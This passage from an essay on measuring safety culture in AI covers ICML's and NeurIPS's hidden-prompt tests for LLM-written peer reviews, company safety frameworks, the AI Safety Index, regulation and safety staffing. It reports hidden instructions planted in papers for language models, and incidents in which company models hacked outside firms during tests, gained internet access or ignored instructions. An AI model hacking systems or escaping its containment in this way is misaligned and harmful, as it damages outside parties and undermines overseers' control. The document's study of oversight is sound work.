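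The test caught 795 reviews (about 1% of all reviews at the conference) by 506 reviewers. The organisers deleted those reviews and rejected 497 papers (about 2% of all submissions) linked to 398 of the reviewers. They removed 51 reviewers completely because more than half of their reviews contained the marks. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* also allows the conference to share the names of rule-breakers with other conferences and journals that ask for them.

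The 1% understates how common violations were, because its denominator includes reviews by people who were allowed some help. At least 5,711 of the 17,886 reviewers were never under the ban, so the 506 caught breaking it were at least 4% of the reviewers it covered. In an anonymous survey after the reviews were finished, 22.5% of respondents who reviewed under the ban reported using a language model anyway. The survey was voluntary, so that figure is rough, but it suggests that the hidden marks missed many violations. The marks couldn't detect a reviewer who asked a chatbot to explain a paper and then wrote the review alone.

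In this case, people's own accounts were probably more accurate than observations of their conduct. The respondents were confessing, which is more believable than claiming to have followed the rules, and they had nothing to lose by it.

### Why surprise matters, and what it costs

An unannounced test has an advantage over an impact statement or a checklist because people don't know when to prepare for it, so looking careful takes about as much effort as being careful. Similarly, a restaurant that knows when the inspector is coming can clean its kitchen the day before, but if the inspector may come on any day, the easiest way to pass is to keep the kitchen clean.

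ICML's test caught 506 people, even though the method was publicly known for almost the whole review period and was easy to get around. A reviewer could delete the hidden instruction or rewrite the chatbot's answer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge both weaknesses and think the test may have caught only the most careless violations.

It also makes the result hard to compare with later years. If a similar test in 2027 catches 100 reviewers, more people may be keeping their promises, or more may have learned to look for hidden text. Changing the type of mark each year would help. A summary of the method for the Peer Review Congress lists other marks that could be used, such as a made-up citation or a particular opening sentence.

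NeurIPS used hidden instructions later in 2026, and some reviewers objected. Sören Auer, a computer scientist at Leibniz University Hannover, wrote, "You do not build a healthy reviewing culture by treating your reviewers as suspects." The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) reports that Auer found the instruction after converting a paper to another file format, and rejected the paper because its authors seemed to be trying to manipulate the review. Auer withdrew the rejection after finding the same thing in a second paper. Other reviewers may have blamed authors in the same way and never learned that the conference was responsible.

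A human reviewer might easily write the telltale phrases that The Transmitter quotes from NeurIPS, such as "The claims of the paper". On their own, these phrases would be much weaker evidence than ICML's random pairs. NeurIPS declined to discuss its method in detail because this would make the test less effective, so outsiders can't judge the test's error rate.

Nihar Shah, who led ICML's test, told The Transmitter that researchers had expressed "overwhelming support" for it. Shah is not a neutral source, but authors do have good reason to be angry about LLM-generated reviews. *LLM Usage and Manipulation in Peer Review* (2025), a post on the American Philosophical Association's blog, suggests that covert marks of this kind might be the most ethical defence available.

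The objection about consent seems the easiest to answer. Reviewers at ICML had agreed to the ban but not necessarily to a hidden test of it. A conference could tell reviewers at sign-up that it will test them, without saying when or how, as sports bodies do with drug tests. The damage to trust is harder to avoid, and the penalties probably make it worse. Rejecting a paper also punishes co-authors who did nothing wrong. If the aim were only to measure conduct, the organisers could publish the total and punish nobody, which would also give reviewers less reason to evade the test.

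### An equivalent for safety

A similar measure for safety would need a situation in which researchers give something up by being cautious and their caution leaves a record. Attacks on AI systems are a good candidate. Researchers who discover how to make a commercial chatbot ignore its safeguards can warn the developer and wait for a fix, or publish at once and avoid the risk of someone else publishing first.

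Conference organizers already know about the problem. Bengio and colleagues reported that some NeurIPS papers in 2021 described attacks on systems in public use without adequate disclosure before publication. The usual remedy is to ask authors to write more about risks. ICML expects authors to identify and thoughtfully discuss the risks of their work, and strongly encourages them to propose ways to reduce those risks, but an author could do all of this without contacting anyone.

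To measure what authors do, someone could take every paper at a few large conferences that reports a successful attack on a named product, and check whether the authors told the developer before the paper became public. The preprint date should usually be used, because the conference may come months later. Two people should classify each paper separately, to show how well they agree. With 300 papers, the estimated share of attacks reported to the developer in advance would be accurate to within about 6 percentage points.

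The papers alone would not be enough evidence, since some authors warn the developer without saying so in the paper, and others may exaggerate. Better evidence would be harder to fake but would take more work to collect.

| Evidence | What it would take to fake it |
|---|---|
| The paper states that the authors told the developer | One sentence |
| The authors supply a dated message | A token email the night before publication |
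| The developer confirms when it received a usable report | The developer's help |
| The authors held back the paper until a repair was ready | A real delay, and the risk of losing priority |

The number of days between warning a developer and publishing would probably be the most informative figure. If conferences made notification compulsory, the share of authors who sent an email would be as uninformative as the share who include a compulsory impact statement, but the delay would still vary. The delay would need some interpretation, because a developer may ignore a report for months, and a model that people have already downloaded can't be repaired for everyone.

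Many research groups publish models and code that other people build on, so an unannounced test is also possible. A tester could look for real faults in a random sample of this work, report each fault privately to the group responsible, and record whether anyone replied, warned users or fixed it. The groups would not know they were being studied, but the tester would not have to lie to them, because the faults would be real, and the groups would benefit from learning about them. Some groups would fail only because the student who wrote the code had graduated, which is still worth knowing if other people depend on the code.

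## AI companies' safety policies and the scorecards that grade them

Conference reviewers and outside testers can't see the research that AI companies keep in house, so outsiders judging these companies usually start with their safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if a model reaches a set threshold. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

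### What a safety framework contains

A framework is mostly a set of conditional promises. The company picks a danger, such as a model that could help a novice make a biological weapon, and describes how it will test for that danger. It sets a threshold and lists the safeguards it will add if a model reaches it. A good framework also names the person or committee that decides whether to go ahead.

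METR (2025), a group that evaluates AI models, outlines a framework that follows the European Union's code of practice. The outline has headings for identifying risks, testing models, monitoring them after release and promoting a healthy risk culture, but a careless company could fill in all of them.

The promises may still affect what companies do. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Safeguards take work and probably annoy some legitimate users, so adding them is better evidence of caution than publishing a framework. We don't know whether these companies would have added them without a framework.

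Some published safety commitments would be hard to break because they require little of the company. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), xAI has set thresholds but has no procedure for using them in decisions about releasing models. OpenAI has a Safety Advisory Group, but the company's leaders can override it. AI companies seldom set numerical thresholds, so it is often unclear what test result would oblige them to act.

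A framework can also leave out much of what happens before release. Alan Chan of the think tank GovAI has warned that companies' published tests may not reflect how they use models in house (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*). In 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, during a test for which OpenAI had switched off safeguards. Anthropic's models hacked three companies during tests that lacked the safety monitoring Anthropic uses on public versions. Switching off safeguards can be a sensible way to find out what a model can do, but the company then has to contain the model some other way.

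Having a safety framework is therefore a weak indicator of a company's safety culture, and it is getting weaker as governments start to require one. Compulsory impact statements are uninformative for the same reason.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades AI companies on what they publish and do. The July 2026 edition of its index covers nine companies and 37 indicators in six domains. The institute's staff gathered evidence up to June 3, including company documents, benchmark results and news reports. They also sent each company 35 questions, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai answered.

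Seven outside experts graded the companies in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. Each expert could decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domain grades, counting an F as 0, a C as 2.0 and an A as 4.0.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
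|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
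| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The reviewers seem to have given little credit for merely having a framework. xAI has published one and got a D for it, while Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have none and got a D-.

Outsiders can't tell how reliable the grades are, because the institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. Small differences in overall score mean very little. If five reviewers graded a domain and one of them raised a company by one step, say from a D to a D+, its overall score would rise by about 0.3 / 5 / 6 = 0.01, which is the whole gap between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud. OpenAI's 2.28 is just below the 2.3 that a C+ is worth, and its grade appears as a C in the report's tables but as a C+ in one sentence. The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is far too large to come from such small changes in grading.

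### Which items score documents

Some of the index's indicators score what a company has written, disclosed or signed. Others score what the company or its models did.

| Domain | Documents, disclosures and statements | Conduct and results |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | How openly the company describes its testing methods | Tests for dangerous capabilities, trials of how much a model helps people do harm, outside testing and review, rewards for finding faults |
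| Current harms | None | Benchmark scores, protection of safeguards, watermarks, privacy, response to incidents, military use |
| Safety frameworks | All four parts of the framework | None |
| Existential safety | Published strategy | In-house monitoring, safety research, support for outside researchers |
| Governance | Legal structure, whistleblowing policy and its publication | Treatment of staff who raised concerns |
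| Information sharing | Published instructions to models, voluntary pledges, answers to the institute's survey, leaders' statements on risk | Incident reports to governments, lobbying on safety laws |

Sorted this way, 17 of the 37 indicators score documents and 20 score conduct or results, though a few could go in either column. This makes the index look more focused on conduct than it is, because much of the evidence in the second column comes from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it can't verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also says that its focus on documentable practices may undervalue important factors, including safety culture.

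Whistleblowing is the only subject on which the index scores both a company's policy and its record. The reviewers found mismatches between the two at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba Cloud that the policies alone would not have revealed. Meta's policy scored reasonably well, but the company had enforced an agreement that stopped someone from criticising it.

A company with a low grade could fairly object that the index treats undisclosed safety work as work not done. The institute concedes that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. The objection is stronger for Chinese companies, which work under binding national rules and may have less reason to publish voluntary commitments. To allow for this, the institute gave reviewers a summary of Chinese regulation. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai also dispute US allegations, included in the index's evidence, that they have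 supported the Chinese military.

Companies could also object to the indicator that records whether they endorsed an October 2025 call to prohibit developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could be very careful and still think a prohibition is the wrong policy. But this is one of 37 indicators, and removing it would hardly turn a failing grade into a good one.

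### The European Union's signs of a healthy risk culture

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI mentions culture directly. Companies can voluntarily sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, though *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may do so in other ways. The overview gives August 2, 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could begin enforcing the underlying rules.

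The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) applies to the models that pose the largest risks. Companies that sign it commit to "promoting a healthy risk culture", and the chapter gives seven example signs of such a culture.

| Sign of a healthy risk culture | What it follows |
|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for instance by explaining the framework to staff | What leaders say |
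| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Conduct that is hard to observe |
| Incentives and independence discourage excessive risk-taking and encourage unbiased assessments | Terms of employment |
| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns, know how to do so and understand the framework | What staff say |
| Staff use internal reporting channels, and the company acts on the reports | Conduct |
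| The company tells staff about its whistleblower policy every year and makes it easy to find | A document and a yearly message |
| The company does not retaliate against people who disclose information about serious risks that they have good reason to believe | Conduct |

The fifth sign, "internal reporting channels are actively used and reports are acted upon appropriately", is the most promising. It resembles INSAG's question about how often researchers used such channels, but also covers the company's response. The first and sixth signs are much easier to produce, because a company could satisfy both with one email a year. The code presents the signs as examples, so a company doesn't have to show all seven.

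Most of the evidence would go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these rules. A company must give it a full report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The AI Office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith. The report must explain why the company considers the risks acceptable and how it decided to proceed, and must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. Random selection is a good safeguard because a company that chose its own samples could leave out the embarrassing ones.

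But these reports are about models, and their required contents don't include staff survey results or the number of concerns staff raise internally. The company must keep records of its key decisions on risk and show them to the AI Office on request. It has to publish only summaries of its framework and model reports, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. It can remove sensitive commercial information from them. A company that surveyed its staff and got bad results would therefore not have to publish them.

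The European Commission says the companies that signed the code have formed a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply it consistently. The taskforce could agree on a common way to report the fifth sign, with each company giving the number of concerns that staff raised, the share it investigated and the share that led to a change. The AI Office could then compare companies, even if no one else saw the figures.

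### What California makes public

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies more on publication. Large developers of the most advanced models must publish a safety framework and follow it. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks and say how much outside evaluators were involved. They must send reports of serious safety incidents and assessments of risks from in-house use to the state's emergency services office. The public will see only anonymised summaries of the incident reports.

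Two other provisions would make it easier to check whether companies keep their promises. A company that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It also must not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it follows the framework, so secretly breaking a published promise carries some legal risk.

The law could also encourage companies to be vague, because a company can hardly break a promise to "take appropriate measures", unlike a promise to stop training at a specific test score. Any measure of safety culture based on promises has to account for how specific they are.

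### Commitments kept

A record of which promises companies keep would measure their conduct more directly than a grade for their safety frameworks. Researchers would list every specific promise in a company's policies, with the date or condition that triggers it. They would later record whether the company kept, broke or withdrew the promise, or whether the condition never arose. Two people should classify each promise independently, because companies and their critics will often disagree about what a promise meant.

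A scorecard that grades a company on the share of its promises it keeps has to count withdrawn promises in the total. Suppose a company makes 20 promises, four of which are hard to keep. If it keeps the 16 easy ones and two of the hard ones, it scores 90%. If it instead withdraws all four hard promises before they fall due, it keeps 16 out of 16 and scores 100%, even though it has kept fewer promises. Counting the withdrawn promises would lower that score to 80%.

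The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger levels. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interprets this as a sign that the voluntary system is weakening before governments have a lasting replacement.

Four events from 2026 show how the approach would work.

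| Event | Had the company promised it? | What did it cost? | Who could check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic loosened its commitment to pause (February) | No, it withdrew a promise | Some reputation | Anyone who compared the two versions |
| OpenAI paused training (September 20 to October 1) | Apparently not in firm terms | 11 days of work on its most capable models | Mainly OpenAI's staff |
| Anthropic delayed training its next model (announced November 30) | Apparently not | At least six weeks on that model | Mainly Anthropic's staff |
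| METR criticised Anthropic's August risk report (November) | Apparently yes, since its policy provides for outside review | An embarrassing public finding | METR, which had seen internal data |

#### Anthropic's change of policy

Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to pause on its own in some circumstances. According to the Future of Life Institute, the new version commits it only to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do. There is a reasonable case for the change. If one company stops and the others continue, a less careful company may take the lead. Openly changing a policy is also better than leaving a promise in place and then breaking it.

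The index's reviewers thought the change had undermined safety frameworks throughout the industry, because a company that waits for its rivals gives them a reason to wait too. The new commitment is also clearly weaker evidence about Anthropic's culture than a promise to pause unilaterally, which would have shown what the company was willing to lose. Anthropic may never have to act on the new commitment, because it depends on what competitors do.

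#### OpenAI's pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Gioino notes that this was its second pause in three months. According to the index, OpenAI had already weakened its pledge to pause by June, so it probably went further in September than its policy required.

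Still, OpenAI stopped only after something had gone wrong. FirstEnergy also kept Davis-Besse shut after someone found the hole in the reactor's lid, and few people would take that as proof of a good safety culture. OpenAI's later changes may be more informative. It now trains these models without live internet access and says it can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. An auditor could test that figure with an unannounced check.

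#### Anthropic's delay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off pretraining its next model until January to improve security and alignment. Pretraining is the first main stage of building a language model. No incident forced the delay, which makes it better evidence of a safety culture than caution after an accident would be.

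How much Anthropic gave up is harder to estimate, because smaller-scale research continues during the delay of at least six weeks and may make up some of the lost time. The forecasting group AI Futures Project modelled the effect in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026). Its median estimate was that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks.

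That forecast is about the benefit to the world, not how much Anthropic gave up. A company can make a real sacrifice that achieves very little, so the small benefit doesn't show that the delay was insincere. It is, however, a reason not to count a six-week delay as six weeks of extra safety. With the delay, Anthropic also promised not to start pretraining before January. If it broke that promise, outsiders would at present probably find out only through a leak.

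#### METR's review

METR, an outside group with access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, mostly because AI was helping with the research. In a separate review, METR found that Anthropic's August risk report had understated this acceleration.

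A scorecard that gave credit for publishing risk reports would have counted the August report in Anthropic's favour. The review shows that the report was wrong on an important point, and also that Anthropic gave access to an outside reviewer who could say so. Both facts should be recorded. But readers have to take much of METR's assessment on trust, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster, which is plausible but also convenient for Anthropic.

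Only the outside review seems to have fulfilled a promise. The companies gave up more by pausing, but neither seems to have been obliged to do so. A record of commitments should therefore list voluntary sacrifices separately, so that a company gets credit for them without raising its score for keeping promises.

Someone would also need the right to check the record. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House body, the SI Force, has given developers of the most advanced models until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Illinois has also passed a law that requires independent audits. Auditors could use a company's computing logs to confirm when a training run stopped and restarted, so the table above would involve much less guesswork.

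### Do disclosures change after harm?

Companies can be judged on their response to past harm as well as on their promises. One public record of that response is their filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must tell investors about material risks, which are those a reasonable investor would consider important. They may be liable for misleading statements, so making a false statement in a filing is riskier than making one in a blog post.

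*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 9,001 incidents of harm from AI to 18,229 filings from 328 companies. Language models sorted the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and the main model's labels agreed closely with a human's on a sample of 100 incidents (kappa of 0.92). For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had a company's filings from before and after the harm.

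| When the company disclosed that type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Both before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

Companies rarely added a risk to their disclosures after it had caused harm. In 1,049 incidents, the company had not disclosed that type of risk in advance, and it did so afterwards in only 99 of them (9%). Where companies had already disclosed the risk, 88% of the passages stayed the same or changed without adding anything about it. Only 23 of the 1,901 incidents (about 1%) led to a revision that referred to the technology, product or harm involved. Tesla, for example, named its Full Self-Driving feature in a filing after a fatal crash. Companies reported only 33 incidents themselves.

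Disclosing a risk in advance is also weaker evidence of foresight than it appears. Filings had disclosed the relevant risk before 62% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches. When the researchers randomly shuffled the types of risk among each company's incidents from the same year, the rate was still 54%. Most of the apparent foresight therefore comes from companies listing many risks, some of which are bound to match.

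The filings have become more complete. The share of incidents whose risk never appeared in them fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. However, disclosure rose for many types of risk at once after ChatGPT's release, which suggests that companies were responding more to general interest in AI than to their own accidents.

Cybersecurity disclosures show how this may continue. Allmendinger and colleagues cite earlier research in which companies' warnings about cyber risk were associated with later breaches. The link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies then began to include such warnings whether or not they were especially at risk. AI warnings have spread too, with the share of S&P 500 companies naming AI as a material risk rising from 12% in 2023 to 72% in 2025.

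A company may have an innocent reason for leaving a filing unchanged, such as an old warning that already covered the harm. The law also requires companies to disclose what matters to investors, so a company can leave out harm to other people if it costs the company little. Filings covered only 2% of social harms such as disinformation, compared with 67% of system failures. The study also leaves out private companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, although OpenAI is linked to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

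For these reasons, filings are a poor measure of safety culture, but the researchers' list of incidents could support a better one. Companies sometimes change their products after those products cause harm. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its driverless cars after an accident in October 2023, and Meta shut down face recognition on Facebook eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute such changes to pressure from regulators, courts and the press. Somebody could match the listed incidents to recalls, withdrawn features and new safeguards, and record how long each company took to act and whether anyone forced it to.

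## Safety hiring, resources and resignations

Hiring people to prevent accidents may be better evidence of a company's safety culture than fixing a product after an accident, because a regulator may have demanded the fix, while hiring is more often the company's own choice. It is also expensive, since safety researchers need salaries and computing power that could have gone into the next product. Resignations may be informative too, because someone who quits over safety gives up a well-paid job. But outsiders have only rough estimates of safety staffing, very little information about computing power, and news reports about the few former employees who chose to speak.

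### How many people work on safety

Olson's Bloomberg column *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (March 2026) roughly estimated how many people worked on safety at the leading companies. According to Mentat's *Safety's rounding error*, which summarises the column, about 373 of the more than 11,000 staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI worked full-time on safety, or about 3.4%. About 200 of them were at OpenAI and two or three at xAI, which leaves roughly 170 at Google DeepMind and Anthropic combined.

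*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that, across the field, about 600 people worked full-time on technical safety research in 2025 and 500 on other safety work such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The count is based on staff estimates for a list of organisations found partly by web search. For some companies, the estimates relied on research agendas and publications. A reader soon pointed out organisations missing from the list. Some of the apparent growth since 2022 could come from more thorough searching.

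The 2025 analysis counts 15 technical safety researchers at OpenAI, while Olson counts 200 safety staff less than a year later. OpenAI is very unlikely to have hired that many people in that time, so most of the gap must come from whom each count includes. The analysis includes only people in teams that work full-time on technical safety, and it probably misses people who publish little. Olson's figure may include people who test products or write policies. Replacing Olson's 200 with 15 lowers the four companies' combined share from 3.4% to 1.7%.

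Estimates of the field's size also vary with who is counted. EA Crux Project's *Safety Research & Resources* contrasts the total of 1,100 with an estimate of "several thousand" by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. The higher estimate includes more researchers at large companies and universities. The true number could be several times the lower figure even if both estimates were made carefully.

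Even an exact headcount would be hard to interpret, because nobody knows what share of staff should work on safety. A company where every engineer runs safety tests might need few specialists, while another might hire 200 and let everyone else assume that safety is not their job. Still, this probably can't explain a difference as large as that between two or three people and 200, because two or three people can't do much testing, however careful their colleagues are.

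### Job advertisements

Job advertisements are public and dated, so outsiders can follow a company's hiring without relying on the totals it reports. Epoch AI, a research group, read the job postings of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind to work out their plans. It found seven robotics roles at OpenAI and nine at DeepMind, and inferred that both were investing in robotics. The same method would work for safety roles.

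Counting job advertisements would introduce its own errors, though. One posting may lead to several hires or none, and a new posting may be meant to replace someone who has left. In September 2026 David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, advertised on X for a "safety transparency editor". Robinson resigned less than a month later, so a count of vacancies would have suggested that the team was growing when it was about to lose a senior member.

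The experience that safety job advertisements ask for may be a more useful measure of safety culture than the number of advertisements. A company that wanted to learn from other hazardous industries could advertise for people who had run safety programmes at airlines or power stations. It could easily list that requirement and then hire someone who doesn't meet it, so an observer should also check who got the job.

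### Relabelling

A company can increase its reported safety headcount without hiring anyone. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees has 30 safety researchers and 40 people who filter offensive chatbot replies. If it renames the filtering team "product safety", its safety staff rises from 3% to 7% of the total, although all 70 people do the same work as before.

The new name might be fair, since people who worry mainly about present harms would have counted the filtering team as safety staff all along. But an outsider could easily mistake the apparent growth for new investment. Companies can also relabel individuals. For example, a researcher who trains models to follow instructions could sit in a safety team or a product team.

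Reorganisations can also make safety work seem to shrink. In February 2026 the newsletter Memorandum relayed a Platformer report that OpenAI had disbanded its Mission Alignment team. This may have ended the work or only moved it, depending on what the members did next. The best way to tell is to compare each member's tasks before and after the change. Outsiders can do this roughly from publications and professional profiles, but the company could do it properly from its staff records.

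### The promise of 20%

In 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team to work out how to control AI systems far more capable than people before they were built. The company publicly promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured. Lawfare notes that this was a substantial commitment, since computing power is OpenAI's main expense.

OpenAI's promise of computing power for its safety team was better than most promises in safety frameworks because it gave a number and named the recipient. OpenAI could have published how much computing power the team used each quarter, and an auditor could have checked the figure against the company's logs, but OpenAI does not appear to have published it.

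In May 2024 Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, the leaders of OpenAI's Superalignment team, resigned, and OpenAI dissolved the team almost immediately. Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". He also complained that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" (Fortune, 2024).

Lawfare concludes that OpenAI had apparently stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. This somewhat overstates the evidence, since Leike had long been in dispute with the company's leaders and most research teams want more computing power than they get. But his complaint was specific, and OpenAI could have answered it with a single figure. A record of commitments should probably list OpenAI's computing pledge as withdrawn, unless the company can show that other alignment researchers received the computing power instead.

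The wording also matters for any future pledge. If a company pledges a fifth of the computing power it has already secured, rather than a fifth of all it will ever have, and its total doubles every year, the pledged amount will be only 2.5% of the total in three years. Outsiders would also need yearly figures, because a company could otherwise put off providing nearly all the computing power until the end of the pledge period.

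### Robinson's resignation from OpenAI

Robinson explained his resignation on October 3, 2026, in an Atlantic essay called "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken". According to The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), he had worked at the company for three and a half years, helped draft its current safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of advanced models. He was therefore responsible for many of the documents that outsiders use to grade OpenAI.

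The essay's main argument is about iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards in response. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes Robinson's objection that this approach, "by its very nature, guarantees periodic failures". Robinson adds that the failures get larger as the systems become more capable, so a method that worked for early chatbots may become intolerable.

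Robinson wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with slow planning and several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. He wrote that he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with experience of keeping aircraft or reactors safe. A longer summary in Chinese, 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, adds a recommendation that, before building much more powerful models, companies develop the science to ensure that models behave safely when nobody is watching.

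The case for iterative deployment is that some faults appear only when many people use a system, and that companies can learn from small failures how to prevent big ones, as aviation has learned a great deal from its accidents. This argument depends on the failures staying small. Robinson's best evidence against it is the Hugging Face breach, which happened during a test rather than a release, but outsiders still bore some of the damage.

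The nuclear comparison is weaker in one respect, because AI researchers know much less about how their models might fail than reactor designers know about reactors. Designers understand most of the ways a reactor can fail, so they know where to put extra layers of protection. Robinson himself calls the AI industry's measures of whether models share human values coarse. That is a reason for more caution, but it also means that AI companies can't simply copy the nuclear industry's procedures. Nuclear standards also don't help much when a company keeps putting off cleaning, as happened at Davis-Besse.

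Some of the essay's claims would make good indicators because OpenAI could confirm or refute them. One is the lack of colleagues from aviation and nuclear power. Robinson can't have met everyone at OpenAI, but the company could count the employees who came from those industries. Another concerns a training run in which, according to 华尔街见闻, monitoring raised an alarm without stopping the model, and a person ended the run two and a half hours later. OpenAI's later figure of 35 seconds covers only the time after an order to halt, and most of the two and a half hours may have passed before anyone gave that order. An auditor should therefore measure the whole time from the alarm to the end of the run.

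OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. He also listed improvements, including tighter security in research environments, more work with outside evaluators and better monitoring. Some evidence supports this reply. OpenAI's September training pause had ended only two days before the essay appeared, and the company had recently cancelled the release of Astra 6.1, a model that often ignored instructions. However, few customers would want such a model, so OpenAI may have given up little by cancelling the release. The reply also doesn't address Robinson's claim that staff were too busy sprinting to consider big changes.

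Robinson is not a neutral witness. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm, though he wrote that the decision to speak was his alone. But Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as calling his former colleagues smart, hard-working people who try to make good choices. If he is right, replacing a few individuals would not solve the problem, which makes this one of the few resignations directly about culture.

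### Other departures in 2026

Several people publicly left AI companies in one week of February 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) described some of them as researchers who had been building safety guardrails. Their reasons for leaving differed a lot. Tech Brew (2026) reports that Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote of "interconnected crises" that went beyond AI and of constant pressure to set aside what matters most. Sharma planned to study poetry. Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, objected to advertising in ChatGPT because users had confided so much in it.

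Both people resigned on grounds of conscience, and Hitzig's concern about privacy is a safety concern by some definitions. Neither resignation is clear evidence that a company skipped a safety test. Counting both as "safety resignations" would obscure this, but excluding Hitzig's would require a justification.

In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives by racing towards more powerful models. Coxon had previously worked at OpenAI, so the warning covered both employers, but the resignation added only to Anthropic's count of departures.

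On October 1 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three researchers. It said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, including in work involving an outside organisation that evaluates AI models (The Straits Times, *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, 2026). OpenAI did not name them. Press reports said that at least two worked on safety and alignment, and that all three had recently posted about AI safety. One wrote in September that they were unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, but very happy to be allowed to say so.

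OpenAI told CBS News that its investigation of three researchers it dismissed had found a pattern of misconduct (*OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). A company has to protect its secrets, and careless handling of them can be a safety problem if it helps someone steal a dangerous model. But if the researchers had given an evaluator evidence of a risk that OpenAI was playing down, the dismissals would be a very bad sign. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, argued that everything depended on the kind of information involved (凤凰网, *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相*, 2026). OpenAI has not said what kind it was, so outsiders shouldn't count the dismissals as evidence for either view.

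### Why a count of resignations misleads

News reports usually name the people who left but seldom give the number who stayed. In August 2024, Fortune (2024) reported a claim by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, that resignations had decimated the company's staff working on the safety of future, highly capable AI. The article named ten people who had left, including Sutskever and Leike. Published estimates of OpenAI's safety staff, though from later years, include both 15 and 200. Ten people would be two-thirds of a team of 15 but a twentieth of a team of 200.

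The rate also needs a comparison with other staff. Here is an invented example of one company over one year:

| | Safety team | Whole company |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 30 | 3,000 |
| Leavers | 6 | 300 |
| Share who left | 20% | 10% |

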